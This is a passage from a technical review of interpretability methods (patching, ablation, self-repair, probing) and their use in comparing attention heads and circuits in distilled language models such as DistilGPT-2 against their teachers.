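If the logit difference is 3 in the first run, −3 in the second and 0 after patching the head, then patching restored half of the gap between the runs. Because the two sentences differ only in who gives the drink, the head must carry information about who gives it.

Patching a head affects every later component that reads its output. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test one route at a time. They replaced a head's output only along paths that led to a chosen destination, such as the final logits or a later head's queries, without passing through any other attention head.

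Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the answer. They found three heads in the last layers, which they called name movers, that directly raised the logit of "Mary". The name movers attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59 and copy the name they attend to. Four earlier heads affect the name movers' queries. When Wang and colleagues replaced what these four heads sent to the queries, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to "John", and the logit difference between the two names fell. Since the change reached the answer through the name movers' queries, this is good evidence that the answer depends on where the name movers attend.

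| Method | What replaces the head's output | What a changed answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | The model needed something the head writes, possibly just a constant |
| Mean ablation | Its average over reference texts | The model needed information that varies between those texts |
| Resample ablation | Its output on unrelated texts | The same, tested with values the head really produces |
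| Activation patching | Its output on a text that differs in one respect | The head carries information about that difference |
| Path patching | The same, but only along a chosen route | The information reaches the answer by that route |

All five methods can produce a change just because they put the model in an unnatural state. This risk is greatest with zero ablation. Only path patching into queries or keys separates a head's attention pattern from the values it copies.

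### How many heads a model can lose

Early ablation studies suggested that most attention heads could be removed with little effect. Michel and colleagues took an English-to-French translation model with 96 self-attention heads in its encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, and zeroed them one at a time without retraining. Only 8 of the 96 removals changed the BLEU score significantly, and half of those improved it. In most layers of this model and of BERT, keeping only the best head was enough. The main exception was the translation model's last layer of attention to the source sentence, where keeping only the best head lowered the BLEU score of 36.05 by 13.56 points.

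Michel and colleagues then removed heads from the whole model together, starting with those that seemed least important. They scored importance by how sensitive the loss 𝓛 is to each head's multiplier, averaged over texts x:

$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads without a noticeable effect, and BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, could lose about 40%. Performance dropped sharply when more were removed. Removing heads one at a time had suggested that a much larger share could be cut. Of the encoder's 96 self-attention heads, 88 made no significant difference when removed alone, but removing 80% of the 96 together lowered BLEU to around 30.

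Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed far more heads, but they let the model adapt. They multiplied each head's output by a gate g that training could open or close, and continued training an English-to-Russian translation model with a penalty on open gates:

$$L=L_{\text{translation}}+\lambda\sum_i P(g_i\neq 0)$$

A larger λ closes more gates. The model lost only 0.15 BLEU on news text with 10 of its 48 encoder heads left, and a version trained on film subtitles lost 0.25 with 4 left. Heads with a recognisable function, such as attending to the next word or from a verb to its object, were generally removed last.

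Michel and colleagues tested which heads a finished model depended on, while Voita and colleagues tested which heads a model could learn to do without. As the gates closed in the second study, some functions moved to the remaining heads, and heads that had attended to neighbouring words also began to track syntax. The result therefore doesn't show that the 38 removed heads were unused in the original model. The second study's procedure is closer to pruning a teacher and retraining the rest as a student.

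More recent work gives some reasons for the surplus. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds that a simplified mathematical model of attention needs roughly one head for each hidden feature in the data, so with 8 heads and 3 features, about 5 heads could be removed. We don't know the number of features in real text, so we can't use this result to calculate how many heads a language model needs. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) describes newer experiments with learned gates, in which some heads help, others interfere, and a head's effect can depend on the context and on which other heads are active. If so, a single importance score per head misses much of that head's effect.

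### Two heads that do the same job

Redundancy alone can make an important head look useless. Suppose that heads A and B both detect the correct name, and each writes 1 when working and 0 when removed. A later feed-forward block reads their sum and computes

$$LD=4\left[\text{ReLU}(a+b)-\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)\right]$$

where a and b are the heads' outputs, LD is the logit difference, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

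| Heads still working | a + b | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 4 |
| Only A | 1 | 4 |
| Only B | 1 | 4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

With a logit difference of 4, the correct name is about 55 times as likely as the wrong one. Removing either head alone leaves the difference unchanged, but removing both reduces it to zero, so the model chooses between the names at random. A researcher who removes heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters, and one who removes A and then B as well would attribute the whole effect to B.

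Patching in the opposite direction gives a different result. If both heads start out disabled, restoring either A or B alone brings back the full logit difference, so restoring identifies both heads, while removing them one at a time identifies neither. But if the block needed both signals, removing either head would eliminate the logit difference and restoring only one would have no effect, so it is safer to run the experiment in both directions.

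Testing groups of heads would also help, but there are too many to test them all. The 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2 form 10,296 pairs and far more larger sets. Wang and colleagues met this problem when they checked whether their circuit of 26 heads was complete. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then compared how well each did the task. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, both should get worse by similar amounts. This held when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But they also found sets, by automated search, whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart in logit difference, compared with the intact model's average of 3.56. The model evidently had ways of finding the name that the circuit did not include.

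### Self-repair

Sometimes a replacement becomes active only after the ablation. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, then had the largest direct effects on the answer. In the intact model, four of these heads already resembled name movers, and one mostly attended to and copied the wrong name.

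Wang and colleagues guessed that this came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards models that can cope with the loss. McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. They removed one whole attention layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and compared the layer's direct effect on the model's top answer with the total effect of removing it. The total effect was usually smaller, even though removing a layer also disrupts later layers that use its output. In the middle layers, where this compensation was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

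These changes took two forms: some later attention layers contributed more to the answer than before, and some feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues use two toy networks to explain why ablation can't distinguish such cases. In both, a component writes x, which equals the input u. In the first network, a later component always writes −x, so the total is always 0. In the second, a later component writes nothing while the earlier one is working and writes u if it is missing, so the total is always u. Removing the earlier component changes neither total, even though it had been producing the whole answer in the second network and its output was always cancelled in the first.

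Rushing and Nanda extended the evidence to individual heads and to ordinary text instead of a few special tasks. They define self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct effect that doesn't appear in the final logit:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta DE$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair for many later heads across several model families, but the amount varied greatly. The same head's contribution might be almost fully replaced on one token and hardly at all on the next, and on some tokens removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

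The term "self-repair" suggests that the model has a mechanism for coping with damage, and Rushing and Nanda doubt that this is generally true. They roughly estimate that the change in the scaling factor S, which is just arithmetic, accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. Much of the rest may come from a few neurons that partly cancel what the head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Under the formula this counts as 0.7 of self-repair, even though no other component took over the head's work, because the direct effect overstated how much the head was adding.

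This kind of cancellation seems to be common in newer models even without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers write to the residual stream. In five of the seven model families tested, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tends to partly reverse the one before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite directions). When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. The pattern is absent from GPT-2, so ablation results from GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 may not carry over to students based on Llama or Qwen.

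For these reasons, an ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that a head is unimportant. A changed answer is better evidence that the head matters, because self-repair is usually partial and a few heads matter far more than the rest, so the important ones still tend to stand out. Rushing and Nanda make this argument in defence of circuit research, where the main question is whether a head belongs in the circuit. They add that nothing seems to replace some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, when they are removed. The size of the change is much less reliable than the fact that the answer changed, and comparisons between models usually depend on the size.

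### Training a probe

Probing leaves the model as it is. A researcher runs the model on labelled examples, saves the vector h at some layer, and trains a classifier to predict the label from it. A linear probe has the form

$$p(y\mid h)=\text{softmax}(Ah+b)$$

Training adjusts only A and b. For a yes-or-no property, it finds one direction w in the vector space, and the probe answers yes when w·h + b is above zero. If the probe does well on new examples, the property is linearly decodable at that layer.

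High accuracy may reflect the probe more than the model. As long as the vectors preserve the input, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them, just as it could from the text itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a recurrent language model, and then trained the same kind of probe on a control task in which every word had a random but fixed label. "Cat" might always be category 17 and "ran" always category 4. There is no rule to discover, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

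$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{linguistic}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

| Probe | Layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The linear probe and the more flexible one were about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the flexible one could memorise almost any labelling, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Probes on ELMo's layer 1 were slightly more accurate than those on layer 2, but clearly less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in layer 1, which helps a probe whether or not the layer represents grammar better. Comparing a teacher with its distilled student has the same weakness, since a probe might do better on the student only because the student's vectors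 stay closer to the input words.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticises control tasks for assuming that a model's vectors can't encode random labels. Although the labels are random, each one depends on the word, which the vectors do encode. The paper tested a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on parts of speech, yet other tests suggested that this probe learned little by itself. Low selectivity may therefore be due as much to the model preserving words well as to the probe memorising.

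Researchers still use the method, and some have adapted it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a given hidden state would succeed. Patching works more often with states from early in a chain of reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 of the real probes they report for their main layers did better than the controls. The average gap in AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

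A probe may also rely on something that is only correlated with the property. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to predict language learners' proficiency from their writing. On texts from the same collections as the training data, the probes' average agreement with the true grades was 0.587, where 1 is perfect. On texts from other collections, it was 0.379, only 0.043 above the baseline. The paper concludes that the probes had largely learned cues such as a text's language and topic.

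### Decodable but unused

Even a selective probe that works on new data shows only that the information is present. Suppose the residual stream at some position is (3, 1), where the second number encodes whether the subject is plural, and the rest of the model uses only the first number. A probe could perfectly recover whether the subject is plural, but that information would not affect the output.

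*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests for use by deleting the property and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. If a linear probe reads the property along direction w, one can remove that direction from every vector:

$$h'=h-\frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

In the example, w is (0, 1), so (3, 1) becomes (3, 0). If the model outputs the sum of the two numbers, its output falls from 4 to 3, which shows that the model used the property. If it outputs only the first number, the output stays at 3 and the model did not use the property. In a real model, several directions may carry the same property, so the procedure has to be repeated until a newly trained probe does no better than guessing.

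The experiments removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's vectors and measured how well BERT could still predict words. High probing accuracy for a property did not mean that BERT used it for its predictions. A probe can therefore rank properties in the wrong order of importance, since one that is easy to decode may matter less than one that is harder to decode.

The method shares some of ablation's weaknesses. Deleting directions can produce vectors that never occur in the model's normal operation, so a fair test also needs to delete the same number of random directions for comparison. The deleted directions may also carry other information that correlates with the property. And a linear procedure leaves behind any information that only a non-linear probe could extract, which later layers might still use.

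### Probing students of different widths

Sarkar and Deka applied probes to distilled language models in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026). Their teacher was Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers and vectors with 1,024 components. They trained five students by logit distillation for 30,000 steps each. The students had the same number of layers as the teacher, but their widths ranged from 128 components (18 million parameters) to 1,024 (405 million).

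The narrower students matched the teacher's outputs much less closely. The remaining loss, measured as per-token divergence from the teacher, was 0.586 for the widest student and 1.320 for the narrowest.

Sarkar and Deka then tested whether six properties of a text were still decodable: whether it was a question, was in French, contained code, or was about sports, law or medicine. For each property, they collected 2,000 examples with it and 2,000 without, averaged each text's vectors at layer 12, and trained a linear probe on 80% of the examples. They probed the teacher and three of the students.

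| | Teacher | Width 1,024 | Width 768 | Width 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation loss | – | 0.586 | 0.652 | 1.320 |
| Question | 74.0% | 77.1% | 75.9% | 75.0% |
| French | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Code | 84.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% | 86.9% |
| Sports | 96.5% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 94.1% |
| Law | 97.8% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| Medicine | 97.6% | 97.4% | 97.5% | 97.1% |

Probe accuracy differed by an average of about 1.3 points between the teacher and the narrowest student, rising on some properties and falling on others. The mean over the six properties is 91.6% for both models. Sarkar and Deka interpret the 2.9-point gain on code and the 2.4-point loss on sports as a sign that the small student reallocated its limited capacity. This seems premature. Each probe had about 800 test examples, so the gain on code could easily be chance, although the loss on sports is somewhat harder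 to dismiss.

They explain the loss by the number of features that a student has room for. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's vectors into many rarely active features, they counted 28,665 features in the teacher's layer 12. Their theory says that a student of width d can hold at most

$$F=d\cdot\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

of them, where α is the share of the time that a typical feature is inactive. With α at about 0.992, each component has room for about 27 features, so the narrowest student can hold 3,446 and must drop the other 25,219. On this view, broad topics survive because hundreds of features support each one, and the student gets worse through the loss of thousands of small distinctions that nobody probed for.

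This is plausible, but the probes don't confirm it. The number of dropped features comes from the formula, and Sarkar and Deka leave tests of individual features to future work. Width can't be the whole explanation, since the student as wide as the teacher still had a loss of 0.586. The probed properties were also very easy to detect. A handful of words is enough to recognise French or a medical text, so the probes would succeed on almost any model that preserves its input.

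The experiment does show that two students can get almost the same probe results even when one matches the teacher much less closely than the other. Probes for finer properties might have separated them, but the researchers would still have had to show that the students used those properties, and that the difference in use caused the difference in loss.

### From one model to two

Ablation and probing can make up for some of each other's weaknesses within a single model. When Haskins and Adams probed DistilGPT-2 for the list of numbers in a prompt, accuracy rose from 4.7% at one layer to 59.9% at the next, which suggests that something in between writes the list to the residual stream. If removing a particular head there lowers the probe's accuracy, that head helps supply the information. If the model's answer also gets worse, and recovers when the researcher restores only that information,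 the answer depends on it. Together, these results would be strong evidence that the head explains the student's answers on that task.

It would not explain why the student is less accurate than its teacher. Suppose that the teacher scores 90% and the student 80%, and that removing a pair of corresponding heads lowers the scores to 60% and 70%. The teacher lost 30 points and the student 10, so the head seems to matter more to the teacher. It is tempting to say that this accounts for the gap, but the difference between the losses is 20 points and the gap is only 10. In general, if M is a model's score, M⁻ʰ its score without the head, and Δ the loss from removing it,

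$$M_{\text{teacher}}-M_{\text{student}}=(\Delta_{\text{teacher}}-\Delta_{\text{student}})+(M^{-h}_{\text{teacher}}-M^{-h}_{\text{student}})$$

This holds for any pair of heads because it follows from the definition of Δ. Another pair might also show a difference of 20 points, and the differences for all the heads need not add up to the gap.

Self-repair, in which later layers make up for a removed head, makes it harder to compare a head's importance in the teacher and the student. For example, a head might add 2 to the correct logit in both models. If later layers make up for 70% of the loss in the teacher but only 20% in the student, removing the head lowers the logit by 0.6 in the teacher and 1.6 in the student. The head would look far more important in the student, although it contributes the same amount in both. This could well happen in practice, because a student with half its teacher's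 layers has fewer components left to compensate.

A result from Voita and colleagues shows that a model's heads alone may explain little about its accuracy. They pruned their translation model to 26 of its 144 heads, counting all types of attention, which lowered its score from 29.6 to 28.90 BLEU. They then trained a new model from scratch with the same number of heads in every layer, and it scored 28.41. Starting from a trained network with more heads gave the pruned model an advantage of about half a point. Counting the heads would show no difference between the two models. Ablating them might show that the models use their heads differently, but not whether that caused the lower score.

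A more direct test would be to make the weaker model's head behave like its counterpart in the stronger one, or to train two students that differ only in that head. If the head accounts for the gap, the gap should shrink more than it does after a similar change elsewhere in the model.

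## Which of the teacher's heads reappear in the student?

Comparing heads in the teacher and the student requires deciding which ones correspond. Haskins and Adams tried to match heads in GPT-2 with heads in DistilGPT-2, as did Nabeelah Faumi and Deshan Sumanathilaka in *What Survives Distillation?*. Both pairs of researchers found good counterparts for only some of the teacher's heads, and concluded that distillation reorganised the teacher's computation to fit into half as many layers. But DistilGPT-2 probably began training with copies of half of GPT-2's layers, including their heads, which would explain much of the evidence more simply.

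Researchers write L4H4 for head 4 of layer 4, counting both from zero. GPT-2's layers run from 0 to 11, and DistilGPT-2's from 0 to 5.

### Heads that continue a sequence of numbers

Haskins and Adams used 100 of the counting prompts described earlier and kept a head or feed-forward block in the circuit if ablating it lowered the logit difference by at least 20%. When they ablated everything outside the circuit, the teacher retained 81% of its logit difference and the student 80%. They inspected where the heads in each circuit attend and matched heads with similar roles by hand.

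| Role | Teacher | Student | Where the head attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number detector | L4H4 | L2H4 | From each number to earlier numbers |
| Number mover | L7H11 | L3H11 | From the end of the prompt to the numbers |
| Successor head | L9H1 | L4H1 | From the end of the prompt to the last number |

The roles came from attention patterns, so Haskins and Adams checked them in other ways. They ran each model on prompts with randomised numbers and patched in outputs from the properly ordered prompts. At the positions of the numbers, only the attention layer containing the detector had an effect, raising the logit difference by 0.41 in the teacher and 0.49 in the student. Within that layer, the effect came from L2H4 in the student, but from both L4H4 and L4H10 in the teacher. For the movers, they patched what the head copies but not its attention pattern. The teacher's mover restored 8.3 times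 as much as the next-best head in its layer, and the student's 6.4 times as much.

To test the successor heads, the researchers converted each head's output directly into scores for possible next tokens and counted how often the correct next number was in the top five. It was there on 87% of prompts for the teacher's head and 97% for the student's, compared with 3% to 5% for the average head. The last number in the prompt was also in the top five on 59% of prompts for the teacher's head, but on only 4% for the student's. The student's head therefore seems to have a narrower function, since it promotes the next number without also promoting the one before it.

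The probes suggest that the student does in one layer what the teacher spreads over several. In the student, the full list of numbers became readable at the end of the prompt in layer 3, which contains its mover head. In the teacher, the probe's accuracy rose from 7.6% to 41.4% in layer 6, one layer before the mover head, and then to 70.1% in layer 7, so something other than the mover head, L7H11, must have supplied much of the list. A probe could also read the correct next number from the teacher with 75.3% accuracy in layer 8, one layer before the successor head, L9H1. So although L9H1 may be the teacher head most like the student's L4H1, it is not the only part of the teacher that works out the next number.

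### A head with the wrong label

The teacher's head L1H5 had no visible counterpart in the student. Earlier researchers had called it a "similar member detection" head because it attends from a word to similar words before it. It also attends strongly from each number to the one before it, so its attention pattern alone allows two interpretations.

Haskins and Adams used probes to choose between them. A probe for whether a token had appeared before was right only 56.5% of the time in layer 1 (chance is presumably 50%) and did best in layer 7, at 82.2%. A probe on the head's value vectors identified the previous number 18.18% of the time, compared with 5.19% in layer 0 and 6.49% in layer 2. They concluded that the head mainly encodes the previous number and that tracking repeated words is secondary. They kept the old name only to avoid confusion.

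This example shows why an attention pattern doesn't establish what a head does. The new label is also only weakly supported, because the probe is right just 18% of the time. It isn't clear that the student lost this function, since the best probe on its heads, in layer 4, reached 16.88%. All of the probe accuracies for the previous number are whole multiples of 1/77, which suggests a test set of 77 examples. If so, the teacher's best head beat the student's best by one example.

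### Does the student depend more on single heads?

Haskins and Adams ablated the matched heads and found that the logit difference fell by a much larger percentage in the student than in the teacher. They conclude that distilled models rely more heavily on fewer components and so are less robust. But the teacher starts with a logit difference of 6.11 and the student with 3.75, so the same absolute loss is a larger percentage in the student. A head that contributed 2.5 to both would account for 41% of the teacher's logit difference and 67% of the student's.

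Multiplying each percentage by its model's starting value gives the loss in logits.

| Head removed | Teacher's loss | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Number detector | 33% (2.0 logits) | 88% (3.3 logits) |
| Number mover | 42% (2.5 logits) | 73% (2.7 logits) |
| Successor head | 35% (2.1 logits) | 78% (2.9 logits) |
| "Similar member" head | 28% (1.7 logits) | No counterpart |

The student still loses more in every row, but the difference is much smaller, and for the mover it almost disappears. Percentages are better for judging how close the student is to failing. Without its mover, the student gives the correct number only about 3 times the probability of the wrong one, while the teacher still gives it about 35 times the probability. Logits are better for comparing how much each model's head contributes, and on that scale the two movers contribute about the same amount.

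Haskins and Adams attribute the larger losses to a lack of backup heads. The teacher's L4H10, which they describe as a likely backup for the number detector, fits this explanation. Removing L4H4 and L4H10 together would test the explanation. If the teacher's loss then rose from 2.0 to about 3.3 logits, the backup head would account for the whole difference between the two detectors.

They also averaged the percentage loss over all heads and feed-forward blocks, using 384 prompts, and repeated this for two other pairs of models. The number of components also distorts this comparison. GPT-2 has 144 heads and 12 feed-forward blocks, or 156 components, while DistilGPT-2 has 78. If the losses from removing each component separately added up to the same total in both models, the student's average would be twice the teacher's because the student has half as many components. The same applies to BERT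 and DistilBERT, and to Llama 3.1 8B and the Depth version of Minitron. The last column below shows the ratio divided by two to remove this effect.

| Teacher and student | Teacher's mean loss | Student's mean loss | Ratio | Ratio ÷ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, DistilGPT-2 | 3.06% | 12.24% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| BERT, DistilBERT | 6.26% | 16.89% | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Llama, Minitron Depth | 0.84% | 2.20% | 2.6 | 1.3 |

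Halving the number of components therefore explains half of the fourfold difference in the GPT-2 pair, leaving a ratio of 2.0, and most of the difference in the other two pairs. Converting the GPT-2 losses to logits as well lowers that ratio to about 1.3. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, and the student's interval, once halved, overlaps with the teacher's in all three pairs.

The student's fragility is still real, since a model with fewer parts loses more, on average, when one of them fails. But any model with half the layers might be fragile in the same way, whether or not it was distilled. To attribute the fragility to distillation, Haskins and Adams would need to ablate a six-layer model trained on ordinary text.

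The percentages are least reliable where the student is bad at the task. DistilBERT's logit difference on the number task was 0.49 on one sample of 100 prompts and −0.17 on the larger sample, so it isn't clear what losing 100% of it means. On name completion, discussed below, DistilGPT-2's starting value was −0.29 and GPT-2's was 3.26. A 20% change is 0.06 logits for the student and 0.65 for the teacher, so it is unsurprising that many of the student's heads seem to matter.

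Llama and Minitron provide better evidence for the claim, because the student's logit difference was slightly larger than the teacher's (4.87 and 4.18). In both models, removing the feed-forward block of layer 0 or layer 1 eliminated the whole logit difference. No other component of the teacher accounted for more than 20% of it, but six others in the student did, all in its last three layers, including heads L15H22 (74%), L13H27 (64%) and L14H1 (46%). The student seems to concentrate this task in a few late components. The result was similar but weaker on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where 1.89% of the student's components and 0.66% of the teacher's caused a loss of more than 10% when removed.

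The BERT pair also contains a counterexample, in which two components with very similar outputs differed greatly in importance. The last feed-forward blocks of the teacher and student produced vectors with a similarity of 0.928, where 1 means that they point in the same directions, but removing the block reduced the logit difference by 77% in the teacher and only 5% in the student.

Haskins and Adams suggest that dependence on single heads could make students fail on unfamiliar inputs. This is possible, but their experiments damaged the models without changing the type of input. A student could perform worse after losing a head even if that head never fails in practice.

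### One task that survives and one that fails

Faumi and Sumanathilaka compared the same two GPT-2 models on two tasks, with 1,000 prompts for each. In the greater-than task, the model completes sentences like "The siege lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any ending above 32 makes sense. They measured the total probability the model gives to such endings. The second task is the name completion with Mary and John that Wang and colleagues studied.

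| | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-than: accuracy | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Greater-than: probability on sensible years | 0.855 | 0.750 |
| Name completion: accuracy | 94.8% | 35.2% |
| Name completion: logit difference | 2.94 | −0.47 |

They describe the student as recovering 87.7% of the teacher's performance on the greater-than task (0.750 divided by 0.855). This is somewhat generous, because a model can score above zero without understanding the task. A model that spread its probability evenly over the endings 00 to 99 would put 67% of it above 32. The student's 87.3% accuracy is still far better than its result on names.

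On name completion, the student scores below the 50% it would get by choosing between the two names at random, and it tends to choose the name that appears twice. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that it may favour names it has seen more often, but they didn't test this. Adding two more mentions of Mary to the prompt would be an easy test, because a student that counts names should then switch to the right answer. Haskins and Adams found the same failure on their own sample.

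Faumi and Sumanathilaka then calculated how much each component adds directly to the answer. On the greater-than task, the largest contributors were head L9H1 and the feed-forward blocks of layers 9 and 10 in the teacher, and head L4H1 and the feed-forward blocks of layers 4 and 5 in the student. The attention patterns of L9H1 and L4H1 had an average correlation of 0.945 and a median of 0.981, where 1 is a perfect match. These are the two successor heads from the number task, so two research groups matched the same heads using different prompts and methods.

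On name completion, no layer of the student contributed more than 0.017 to the correct name, compared with 2.74 for layer 9 of the teacher. Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that distillation preserves a circuit if its critical steps fit into the student's depth, and destroys it otherwise. They call this a candidate explanation that needs testing on more circuits and models. It is hard to evaluate with two tasks, particularly because both depend on heads in the teacher's last three layers, and the explanation gives no independent way to tell which circuit should fit.

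### Similar patterns, different jobs

The name-completion results also show that a match between attention patterns can be misleading. Faumi and Sumanathilaka took five teacher heads that they class as name movers (heads that copy the correct name into the answer) and looked for each one's best match among the student's 20 largest direct contributors. The highest correlation was 0.78, between the teacher's L11H2 and the student's L1H6.

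They also gave each head a name-mover score: its attention from the end of the sentence to the correct name, minus its attention to the repeated one. None of the student's matched heads kept any of the teacher's score. For the pair with the 0.78 correlation, their table lists the share kept as undefined. But L1H6 was also the best match for two other name movers, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.65 and shares of −14.6% and −21.3%. The negative shares presumably mean that L1H6 attends more to the repeated name than to the correct one. That would be true whichever teacher head it is compared with, so the 0.78 correlation didn't mean that L1H6 was doing a name mover's job.

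Suppose, for example, that a teacher's head and a student's head attend to five tokens, the first of which is an attention sink.

| | First token | and | Mary | John | to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's head | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Student's head | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

The teacher's head attends more to Mary and the student's attends more to John, so they support opposite answers. Yet the correlation between their attention rows is 0.97, because both heads put most of their weight on the first token. That shared weight affects the correlation more than the difference between the names, which is what matters for the task.

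The correlation of 0.945 on the greater-than task needs the same caution. Faumi and Sumanathilaka list five example prompts with the attention that each head gives to the last two digits of the starting year. In four of the five, both heads give these digits less than a quarter of their attention, so most of the correlation may come from attention to other parts of the prompt.

The correlation of 0.945 between L9H1 and the student's head may not be exceptional for this pair of models. On ordinary children's stories, heads in corresponding layers of the two models had an average cosine similarity of 0.894, with a range from 0.610 to 0.993. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because they come from different measures and different text. A fair baseline would be the correlation of L9H1 with each of the student's other 71 heads on the greater-than prompts.

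The stronger evidence for matching L4H1 with L9H1 is their outputs. Both heads contribute directly to the greater-than answer and promote the next number in the counting task. The name-mover candidates matched only in where they attend.

### What the student inherited

Both heads in every matched pair in the table of number heads have the same head number: L4H4 and L2H4, L7H11 and L3H11, L9H1 and L4H1. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so if a network had learned the teacher's circuit from scratch, its head numbers would match the teacher's only by chance.

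The code that Hugging Face, the company behind both students, used to create DistilBERT may explain why the numbers agree. Hugging Face's *[distillation] big update w/ new weights* (2019) includes a script that builds the untrained student from the teacher's layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11, which become layers 0 to 5. The script copies each layer's query, key, value and output matrices and its feed-forward block, and keeps the heads in their original order. It can copy complete layers because the teacher and student have vectors of the same length. *GUIDE* (2025) criticises this requirement as too restrictive for students narrower than their teachers.

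That script covers BERT and a related model, RoBERTa. Hugging Face reports applying the same method to GPT-2, so DistilGPT-2 probably started from the same six layers. If so, teacher layers 4, 7 and 9 became student layers 2, 3 and 4, and the three matched student heads began as exact copies of their teacher counterparts. The table uses the same layer list for all the heads Haskins and Adams matched in this pair of models, including four from their name-completion study.

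| Role | Teacher's head | Matched student head | Where the student's head probably came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number detector | L4H4 | L2H4 | L4H4 |
| Number mover | L7H11 | L3H11 | L7H11 |
| Successor | L9H1 | L4H1 | L9H1 |
| Previous token | L4H11 | L2H11 | L4H11 |
| Induction | L5H5 | L3H10 | L7H10 |
| Name mover | L9H9 | L5H2 | L11H2 |
| Duplicate token | L0H1 | L0H5 | L0H5 |

Four of the seven matches are what copying would produce. A student head picked at random has a 1 in 72 chance of being the right copy, so four such matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

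Two of the remaining matches also make sense. The student's L3H10 behaves like an induction head, one that attends back to an earlier occurrence of the current token or to what followed it. Haskins and Adams compared it to the teacher's L5H5, which is in a layer that was not on the list. But L3H10 would have started as a copy of L7H10, which Faumi and Sumanathilaka list among the teacher's induction heads. They also list L11H2, the probable source of the student's L5H2, among the teacher's name movers. In both cases, the student's head seems to have inherited its role from a different teacher head of the same type.

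The layer list also explains some of the losses. Layers 1 and 8 are not among the six that Hugging Face copied, so the student would have lacked head L1H5 and feed-forward block 8 from the start, whatever their value. Haskins and Adams instead suggest that the student dropped L1H5 because it wasn't important enough to justify its parameters. They interpret the loss of block 8, which slightly favoured the wrong number in the teacher, as a sign that distillation filters out unhelpful behaviour. BERT's head for detecting repeated words, which has no counterpart in DistilBERT, is also in layer 1.

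The claim that the student merged two feed-forward blocks is harder to dismiss. Student block 4, which probably began as a copy of teacher block 9, has a similarity of 0.634 to block 9 and 0.687 to block 10 after training. It may have learned some of block 10's function after that layer was removed. Testing this would require the similarity between the teacher's blocks 9 and 10. If that is also about 0.7, the student's block would resemble block 10 without having learned anything from it.

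Training changed the inherited heads. If L4H1 started as a copy of L9H1, its attention from the end of the prompt to the last number rose from 0.55 to 0.71, and it largely stopped promoting the number already given. This is probably the most interesting evidence in either study about what training does to a head, because the starting point is known. It suggests that training sharpened an existing successor head rather than moving the function from layer 9 to layer 4.

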